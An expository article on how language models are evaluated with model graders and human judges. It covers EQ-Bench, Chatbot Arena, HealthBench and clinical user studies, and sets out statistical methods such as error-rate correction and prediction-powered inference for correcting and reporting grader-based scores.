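Surge AI reports that the grader on EQ-Bench's creative-writing leaderboard agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. "As little as" suggests that 43% is the lowest of several results, so it may not be typical. Surge AI also sells human evaluation and data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that automatic grading fails.

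Its examples are still useful because readers can judge them directly. One prompt was for a short story about moving from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. A model that ranked second on EQ-Bench used four metaphors in its first five sentences and continued the story until the narrator had a law degree and an ex-wife. Several expert writers all preferred Gemini 3 Flash's story. The EQ-Bench grader rated the other model's story better on seven of nine qualities, including coherence and following instructions. It marked that story down for wordiness and "poetic overload", but these counted for less than the rest.

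Some of this is a matter of taste, since a reader may enjoy metaphors. But the user had asked for a story about the transition to college, and a story that covers most of a law career does not fit that request. In another example, the prompt asked for a text message from an angry mother, and the grader praised a formal letter for its clear organisation, applying a general standard of good writing that did not suit the occasion.

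Surge AI's alternative, Hemingway-bench, uses screenwriters, poets, copyeditors and other experienced writers as judges instead of a model. They made more than 5,000 blind comparisons and put Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in the top three places. The judges came from Surge AI's own platform, so an independent group of writers would be a useful check on both the ranking and the 43% figure.

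### Whose preference should count?

Whether a high score means a better text depends on who will read it and what it is for. A parent can judge better than a poet whether a bedtime story suits a particular child, but a professional writer is more likely to notice a continuity error, such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. The marketers in Bhat and colleagues' study chose the ideas they would take forward at work, but their choices don't show whether customers would respond to the campaigns.

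Preferences also vary within a profession. American marketers favoured o3, while British and Australian ones favoured DeepSeek Chat, although the differences were small. But Fein and colleagues cite older psychology research in which expert readers agreed closely in ranking creative prose and poetry.

Arena-Hard combines all its creative prompts into one win rate, so it cannot show that one model writes better advertisements and another better poems. A developer with a particular audience would learn more by asking some people from that audience to compare a few dozen texts, even if the result had a wide confidence interval.

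### Chatbot Arena as a yardstick

The main evidence for Arena-Hard's validity is its agreement with Chatbot Arena, so faults in Chatbot Arena's votes affect the benchmark too. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues argued that Chatbot Arena favoured large companies. Chehbouni and colleagues summarise the main charges as follows. Companies such as Google and OpenAI received more of the site's data, which made it easier to tune models to its voters' preferences, and developers could test models privately and disclose only some of the results. Singh and colleagues counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

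Testing many versions raises a developer's best score even when no version is better than the rest. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and each score has a typical random error of 5 points. The highest score will be about 10 points too high on average. New votes after the release would gradually correct this error, but the developer would keep whatever it had learned about voters' tastes.

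Meta advertised second place on Chatbot Arena for Llama 4 Maverick, but the model that earned it was an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation. When the site added the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd. Tuning for conversation had evidently made a large difference to the votes.

Chatbot Arena's operators replied that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. They changed their submission rules and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons for others to inspect. They also disputed much of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, arguing that it contained factual errors and that every developer could submit models for testing before release. They said it was not unfair treatment if one company chose to submit more models than another. Their argument addresses the charge of favouritism better than it addresses the statistical problem, which arises whenever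 a developer tests many versions and publishes the best score.

Surge AI criticises the voters themselves. It claims that they often spend only seconds on a comparison and reward confident prose and polished formatting, while coherence and originality take longer to judge. It supports this with examples but gives no timings. Chiang and colleagues' 2024 study of the site gives some reason to trust the votes. Voters agreed with fact-checking graduate students on 72% to 83% of comparisons, while the students agreed with each other on 79% to 90%.

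If votes reward first impressions, a grader that correlates highly with them may not be a good judge of quality. A grader that also favors confident prose would match the votes better than one that reads carefully and detects flaws that voters missed. Style control would not solve this problem because it does not adjust for confident wording. Arena-Hard's coding and mathematics prompts allow a better check because someone can run the program or verify the solution.

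### Physicians' answers to HealthBench

For health advice, an obvious comparison is with physicians. OpenAI had physicians answer HealthBench conversations themselves, with and without answers from its models to work from. Inspect Evals gives the average scores:

| Who wrote the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 0.13 |
| Physicians with answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview | 0.31 |
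| Physicians with answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 without physicians | 0.49 |

The score must depend heavily on something other than medical skill. Otherwise, the first row would mean that physicians give worse health advice than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.16, and that is hard to believe.

The format partly explains the physicians' low scores. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledges that doctors do not normally write chatbot-style answers. A doctor might only tell the man whose father has slurred speech to call an ambulance, and miss the rubric's other points. OpenAI's length adjustment would not close the gap with GPT-5. It adds about 9 points to a 500-character answer, which would raise the physicians' average from 13 to 22, while GPT-5's adjusted score is 57.7.

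HealthBench's conversations also differ from medical practice. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng et al.) points out that models generated most of them. A physician in a clinic can examine the patient and choose each question based on the previous answer. In HealthBench, a model can earn points for asking a good question, but it never gets an answer.

Physicians' edits raised the scores of the older models' answers but not those of GPT-4.1 and o3. Perhaps there was little left to improve, or the physicians made improvements that the rubrics did not register. Correcting a dangerous overdose could leave the score unchanged, because few rubrics check doses, and removing unnecessary advice could lower it.

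HealthBench Professional offers a fairer comparison, because its physicians had unlimited time and internet access. The Decoder reports that their answers scored 43.7, compared with 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians. Without the clinical software, GPT-5.4 led the physicians by only 4.4 points. Each physician had to satisfy a rubric written by another physician, who might have had different priorities. The models were graded on the same rubrics, but developers may have trained them on similar lists of criteria.

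Both comparisons show that models can write answers that include more of what physicians ask for than other physicians' answers do. This is an advantage when the written answer is the product, as with a referral letter or a reply to a patient's message. But a doctor also has to find out what is wrong, carry out the treatment and change it if it fails, so this advantage doesn't make the model the better doctor. PhysicianBench, one of the tests in *InclusionMed*, comes somewhat closer to this work. In each of its 100 cases, a model must find information in simulated patient records, take action and document it, and the case counts as a success only if every check passes.

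Before launching ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI also asked doctors to judge its answers more directly. They tested it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated all but about 28 of the answers (99.6%) safe and accurate. OpenAI ran this test itself, but the result suggests that a model can score 59 on the rubric and still give answers that doctors almost always find acceptable.

### Blind ratings of real questions

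*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, by Vishwanath and colleagues, provides independent evidence that HealthBench scores carry over to practical questions. The study first compared general models with tools for doctors on HealthBench and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A reviewer objected in the study's *Peer Review File* that OpenAI had developed HealthBench, its grader and one of the best-scoring models.

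The researchers responded by collecting 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked a chatbot during routine care. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them:

| System | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.62 |
| GPT | 3.54 |
| Claude | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
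| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All twelve physicians ranked the three general models above the two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate. This result, from new questions and human judges, supports the benchmark's broad conclusion but not a finer ranking, because the three general models did not differ significantly from one another. The systems also did not differ significantly in how often they gave harmful or invented information, so the higher ratings do not show that the general models' answers were safer for patients.

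### When people talk to the chatbot

A good answer helps only if the person describes the problem well and then acts on the advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. The University of Oxford calls the study the largest user study of its kind in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026).

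Each participant played a patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. They had to name possible conditions and choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any other source, such as a web search. They also tested the three models on the task without participants, with the full scenario in the prompt.

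| Chatbot | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Whichever chatbot they used, fewer than 34.5% of participants named a relevant condition in their final answers. The control group did significantly better. Participants with a chatbot chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group. The chatbots alone chose it 56.3% of the time on average.

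In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and the conditions participants chose were correct only slightly more often. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but a chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

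High exam scores did not ensure that people using the chatbots did well. The chatbots sometimes scored above 80% on related MedQA questions when people using them were right less than 20% of the time. When simulated patients replaced the participants, they named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, but their results showed no relation to which scenarios real people found difficult.

The trial took place in autumn 2024, before HealthBench existed, so it does not show that HealthBench scores fail to predict results with users. Newer models may also ask better questions. But HealthBench has the same limitation, because it supplies the user's side of the conversation in advance and scores the reply, not what the user understands or does. The trial's participants were also acting, and someone who is really ill might describe symptoms more fully or leave out more because of stress.

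### Tests of triage advice

Advice on how urgently someone needs care looks easier to score, because each case has a correct level of urgency. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues gave OpenAI's consumer health service 60 cases, each in 16 variations. In 52% of emergencies, the service recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

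Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found that this figure rests on only four of the cases, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. With 16 variations each, they account for 64 answers, of which 33 were not urgent enough. The original test also made the model choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. The researchers could not get ChatGPT Health in their region, so they tested six other models on the basic version of each case:

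| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Not urgent enough, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| As a patient might write it | one letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| As a patient might write it | free text | 78.7% | 50% |

Natural wording alone made little difference in the emergency cases, but free-text answers looked much worse. All the failed free-text answers recommended same-day care, which the scoring counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". That is a less alarming error than telling someone to stay at home, though a few hours can matter in severe asthma. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient was to check or report, and a test with only one reply cannot show what the model would have recommended after that.

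The effect can also go the other way. In a separate experiment with another asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option in 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it answered in its own words. HealthBench doesn't make models answer with a letter, but it has the same difficulty with advice that depends on the patient's next message.

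Results for one health tool may not apply to another. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found that OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, leaned toward caution. A test that counted only missed emergencies would give a cautious tool a high score, even if the tool also sent people with minor complaints to hospital.

### Clinicians with an AI assistant

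Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, built AI Consult, a tool that uses a model to check clinicians' notes during a visit and warn them of possible errors. OpenAI, a partner in the research, reported that in an early study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o (Michigan Public, 2026). The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the trial included more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made better decisions and kept better notes, but short-term patient outcomes did not change significantly. Treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it, according to ReachMD, a medical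 education outlet.

Failures were so rare that a modest effect would have been hard to detect. With about 4,800 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a failure rate roughly 0.4 percentage points lower to one 0.8 points higher. The true interval is wider because patients who saw the same clinician are not fully independent. The results are therefore consistent with a small benefit or a small harm.

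GPT-4o scores about half as high as GPT-5 on HealthBench, yet it helped these clinicians make better decisions. Penda Health had designed the tool to interrupt only when something might be wrong, and the clinician could examine the patient before deciding whether to follow its advice. A trial that gave clinicians the same tool with two different models would show whether the model with the higher HealthBench score helps them more.

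## Correcting scores for grader error and reporting them

Developers can use human labels to correct a grader's scores as well as to check the grader. If people and the grader judge some of the same answers, developers can measure how often the grader errs in each direction, then use a formula to correct for the expected error in thousands of other verdicts. The corrected score estimates what those people would have given, so it reflects their mistakes and disagreements. It also cannot account for criteria missing from the rubric.

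### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose a grader recognises met criteria with probability *a* and unmet ones with probability *b*. If a model's answers truly meet a share *p* of the criteria, the share that the grader marks as met is on average:

observed share = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

The first term is the met criteria that the grader recognises, and the second is the unmet ones that it wrongly passes. Solving for *p* gives the correction:

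p = (observed share + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to graders.

Take two models that both truly meet 60% of the criteria. The grader recognises 90% of the met criteria in both models' answers. It recognises 80% of the unmet criteria for model X but only 60% for model Y, whose wrong answers sound more convincing. The observed shares are:

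X: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%

Y: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%

Y seems to lead by 8 points. Correcting each score with that model's own error rates gives 60% for both. But if a developer measures the error rates on X's answers and uses them for both models, Y's corrected score is (0.70 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 71%, and its false lead grows to 11 points. Developers therefore have to measure the error rates separately for each model.

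The direction of the error also depends on how good the model is. In an example by Lee and colleagues, a grader with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.7 overrates models that truly pass less than 75% of the time and underrates those that pass more often. GPT-4o mini's HealthBench scores followed this pattern.

The divisor, *a* + *b* − 1, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random. Dividing by a small number magnifies the uncertainty in the observed share and in the error rates, so the correction is least reliable for the least accurate graders.

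### Prediction-powered inference

A second method, prediction-powered inference, skips the error rates and measures the average gap between people and the grader:

estimate = grader's average on unlabelled items + (human average − grader's average) on labelled items

Suppose the grader marks 70% of 1,000 unlabelled criteria as met for model Y. On another 100 criteria, chosen at random, it marks 72 as met and physicians mark 61. The corrected estimate is 0.70 + (0.61 − 0.72) = 0.59.

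A tuned version gives the grader less influence if its verdicts are only loosely related to the human ones:

estimate = human average + λ × (grader's average on unlabelled items − grader's average on labelled items)

With λ = 0 the grader has no influence, and with λ = 1 the formula matches the first one. The best λ for model Y is about 0.52, which gives 0.61 + 0.52 × (0.70 − 0.72) = 0.60.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the error-rate correction unless the grader is perfect. They also showed that for yes/no verdicts, no standard method is more precise than the tuned version when there are many labels. The table applies their formulas to the two example models, with 1,000 grader verdicts and 100 human labels for each. It shows the expected estimates and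 95% confidence intervals:

| Method | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader score | 62% ± 3 | 70% ± 3 |
| Error-rate correction | 60% ± 11 | 60% ± 16 |
| Human labels alone | 60% ± 10 | 60% ± 10 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% ± 8 | 60% ± 9 |
| Tuned version | 60% ± 7 | 60% ± 8 |

The raw score has the narrowest interval, but for model Y that interval does not contain the true value. The error-rate correction is less precise than averaging the 100 human labels alone. Even the tuned version narrows model Y's interval only slightly.

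For HealthBench, developers could apply the first formula to whole rubric scores, since the formula doesn't require yes/no verdicts. Physicians would grade a random sample of a model's answers against the full rubrics, and the correction would be the average difference between their scores and the grader's. Developers would have to compute the interval by resampling whole conversations, because the verdicts within a conversation are related.

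### How the corrections perform on real models

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on about 1,400 Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. For each pair of models, they used a random 10% of the votes as labels and repeated this 1,000 times. Intervals around the raw win rate were supposed to contain the true win rate 90% of the time, but in three of the six combinations of grader and opponent they never contained it. The tuned method's intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide on a 100-point scale. The intervals from the error-rate correction were 76 to 96 points wide.

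However, each set of labels had only 41 to 49 votes. The usual formula gives intervals 23 to 26 points wide from those votes alone, so the grader's hundreds of verdicts apparently did not make the intervals any narrower.

Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the error-rate correction. The correction removed most of the bias in six older models' win rates on Chatbot Arena, but averaging the same number of human labels would have been more precise for all seven graders they examined there. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to being worth using. A grader that recognises both kinds of verdict equally well must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to beat human labels alone, even with unlimited grader verdicts. GPT-4.1 mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons are easier.

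Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when two models share one set of error rates. The models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, whose correct answers are known. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader and 95% intervals in brackets:

| Method | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
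|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Error-rate correction, shared rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Error-rate correction, separate rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, *a* + *b* − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the grader was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers. The shared correction turned a small true lead into a large deficit, and nothing in its interval indicated a problem. Using separate rates for each model avoided this false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference identified the correct leader but estimated the lead at three times its true size.

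Fiedler recommends measuring *a* + *b* − 1 for each model before comparing their scores. A clear difference in this value rules out using the same rates for both models, but shared rates can mislead even when no clear difference is found. In mathematics, the two models' values did not differ significantly, yet the shared correction produced a false gap of nine points.

### Choosing the labelled answers

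Prediction-powered inference has its own weakness, because it needs the labelled answers to resemble the rest. Suppose a developer saves money by reusing labels from an easier set of questions, on which model Y meets 80% of the criteria. The grader marks 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% of those criteria as met, because its two kinds of error cancel out. The measured gap between the grader and the labels is zero, so the method leaves Y's score at 70%. The error-rate correction would still give 60%, provided the grader makes each kind of error equally often on both sets. Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction for this reason.

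Reusing HealthBench's public physician labels to correct a new model's score is unsafe with either method. The labelled answers come from other models, and the grader may have different error rates on the new model's answers. Physicians also marked 77% of the labelled items as met, and that share may be different for the new model. A developer who wants a trustworthy correction needs some labels on the new model's own answers.

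*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) tries to relax these assumptions by including the grader's error rates in the estimate, and it can let those rates vary between groups of answers. This could help if a grader is reliable on emergencies but not on doses, although each group would still need labels.

### Why a grader saves at most half the labels at the frontier

More grader verdicts cannot replace human labels indefinitely. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that the possible saving depends on the correlation ρ between the grader's verdicts and the true ones:

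largest share of human labels saved = ρ²

This applies to any method that gives unbiased estimates from randomly chosen labels, however many grader verdicts it uses. Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the grader is right no more often than the model it grades, so such a grader can at most halve the number of labels needed.

Suppose, for example, that a model answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, and a grader judges 90% of both the right and the wrong answers correctly. The grader rejects 90 of the 100 wrong answers but also 90 of the 900 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Here ρ² is 0.39, so a developer who would have needed 1,000 human labels without the grader still needs about 610, even with millions of grader verdicts.

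This matters most for new models that are better than any available grader, because people also find those models hardest to judge. On HealthBench Consensus, leading models score about 95, so the limit applies unless the grader is right on more than about 95% of the criteria, which is hard to achieve given how often physicians disagree. On the full benchmark, where scores are below 60, a grader can be right more often than the model meets criteria, so the theorem does not impose the limit. The saving may still be modest, and for model X, whose grader is right 86% of the time, it is almost exactly half.

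The grader may replace a much smaller share of human votes in pairwise comparisons. If two models are evenly matched and the grader agrees with people 70% of the time, as GPT-4.1 did when picking readers' favourite stories, ρ² is 0.16 and the grader can replace at most 16% of the votes.

In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that model grading cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts helped a little, but the reduction was still less than half when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5.

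The limit is looser when checking an answer is easier than writing one. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, it can save at most three quarters of the labels. Many HealthBench criteria, such as whether an answer says to call an ambulance, may be easier to check than to meet.

Even a grader that is correct 90% of the time can overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10, so without further information it can reliably rank only models more than 20 points apart.

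### Bias-bounded evaluation

Human labels are expensive. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them but offers a different guarantee, a limit on how much a score can change when an answer changes in a way that shouldn't matter.

The method first makes altered copies of the answers, for instance with a new layout, and measures how far the grader's scores typically move. It then shrinks all the scores toward a central value and adds a little random noise. The guarantee is:

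P(change in the final scores > τ) ≤ δ

The developer chooses the tolerance τ and the failure probability δ. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, an alteration of the kind measured has at most a 1% chance of moving the final scores by more than 0.5.

The method relies mainly on shrinking the differences between scores. The proof requires the typical movement to be less than τ / √(2/δ), which is 0.035 with these settings. If altered answers typically move the scores by 0.2, the method must shrink every difference to less than 18% of its original size. The proof also sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum, and less noise keeps the scores closer to the originals.

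Feuer and colleagues tested the method on Arena-Hard's prompts with four graders, including GPT-4o mini and QwQ-32B. The final scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original ones, and most correlations were above 80%. These correlations measure how much of the original ranking survived, but not whether that ranking was right. If a grader consistently preferred long answers, its ranking could stay nearly the same and still reflect that bias.

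The guarantee covers one fixed set of answers and the alterations the developer measured, plus unknown alterations whose effect is no larger. It also assumes that the sampled alterations estimate the typical movement well. By definition, the altered set differs from the original in only one answer, whereas a habit such as heavy formatting affects all of a model's answers.

The method cannot detect an error that stays the same when the answer is altered. A grader that accepts a hundredfold overdose however the answer is laid out would look perfectly stable. The method also misses self-preference unless the alterations remove whatever the grader recognises. The paper acknowledges that the method does not establish accuracy, so "provably unbiased" in its title overstates what was proved.

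### Making comparisons reproducible

Even a well-corrected score is hard to interpret if nobody can repeat the test. *JudgeArena* presents a single program that runs AlpacaEval, MT-Bench, both versions of Arena-Hard and a translated version of Arena-Hard in 23 languages. Users can change the grader without changing anything else. The program saves each run's command, grader instructions, software versions and verdicts, so another team can check the results or analyse them differently.

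The software also supports graders whose weights anyone can download. Companies can alter or withdraw hosted models, and OpenAI has begun retiring GPT-4o, the translated benchmark's original grader. On recent Chatbot Arena votes, the open model Gemma 4 31B agreed with voters as well as any grader tested, for $0.25 per thousand verdicts. Its kappa with voters was only 0.17, but the researchers reached no more than about 0.2 when they judged 200 comparisons themselves.

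JudgeArena's scores are not comparable with Arena-Hard's published tables, because by default JudgeArena has the judge model mark each answer from 0 to 10 instead of choosing one of five verdicts. A formula converts the difference between the two marks into a probability of winning, so an answer marked 10 has a 57% chance against one marked 9 and a 94% chance against one marked 1.

The software can also estimate a model's Chatbot Arena rating without new human votes. The estimates were off by an average of 54 points on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. An error of that size would make one of two equally good models appear to have a 58% chance of winning instead of 50%. The estimates are accurate enough to place a model roughly, but not to rank close competitors.

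Saved settings do not make a run perfectly repeatable, and a grader that can be changed easily makes it easier for people to pick the settings that favour their own model. The researchers' answer is to publish the saved files with the scores and to avoid copying figures from tables made with other versions.

### What a report should contain

A reader can judge a model-graded score only if the report includes enough to show how the grader may have influenced it:

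| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Grader version, instructions and settings | Changing the grader can move a HealthBench score by ten points |
| Unchanged reruns | They show which differences are within the noise |
| A second grader | A lead that disappears may reflect one grader's preferences |
| Raw and adjusted scores, with answer lengths | An adjustment for length can reverse a ranking |
| Agreement with people on the same kind of item | A grader can be good at spotting missing advice and bad at checking doses |
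| Intervals that include grader error | The usual interval for model Y, 67% to 73%, excludes the true 60% |

Yorke recommends choosing a few reasonable alternative set-ups in advance, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards, and running each twice. One rerun of the main set-up is not enough, because repeatability varies with the instructions. The report should give the change in the overall score and the share of individual outcomes that changed.

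Rerunning a grader also gives a baseline for its agreement with a second grader. In Yorke's study, GPT-4.1's verdicts had a kappa of 0.76 with its own verdicts from another run, 0.44 with Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 0.55 with Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Some of the disagreement between two graders is therefore noise that each would also show between its own runs.

For each model tested, evaluators should report the grader's agreement with people separately for met and unmet criteria, because one overall percentage is not enough to calculate a correction. They should also report who provided the labels, how many there were and whether they cover the tested model's own answers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages*, a 2026 paper with a checklist for such studies, adds that authors should state whether the grading model graded other models'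 answers or labelled some other text.

Intervals need an explanation because they can cover different sources of uncertainty. Arena-Hard's official intervals, for example, leave out any error that the grader makes consistently. Fiedler asks authors to state whether an interval reflects the choice of prompts, the human labels, repeated grading or a combination. When two models answer the same prompts, resampling should keep their answers to each prompt together.

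For the example models, such a report would give raw scores of 62% and 70%, then corrected scores of 60% for both, with intervals of 53% to 67% and 52% to 68%. Someone who saw only the raw scores would choose model Y. If the grader is close to guessing on one model's answers, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the correction that gives the best result.
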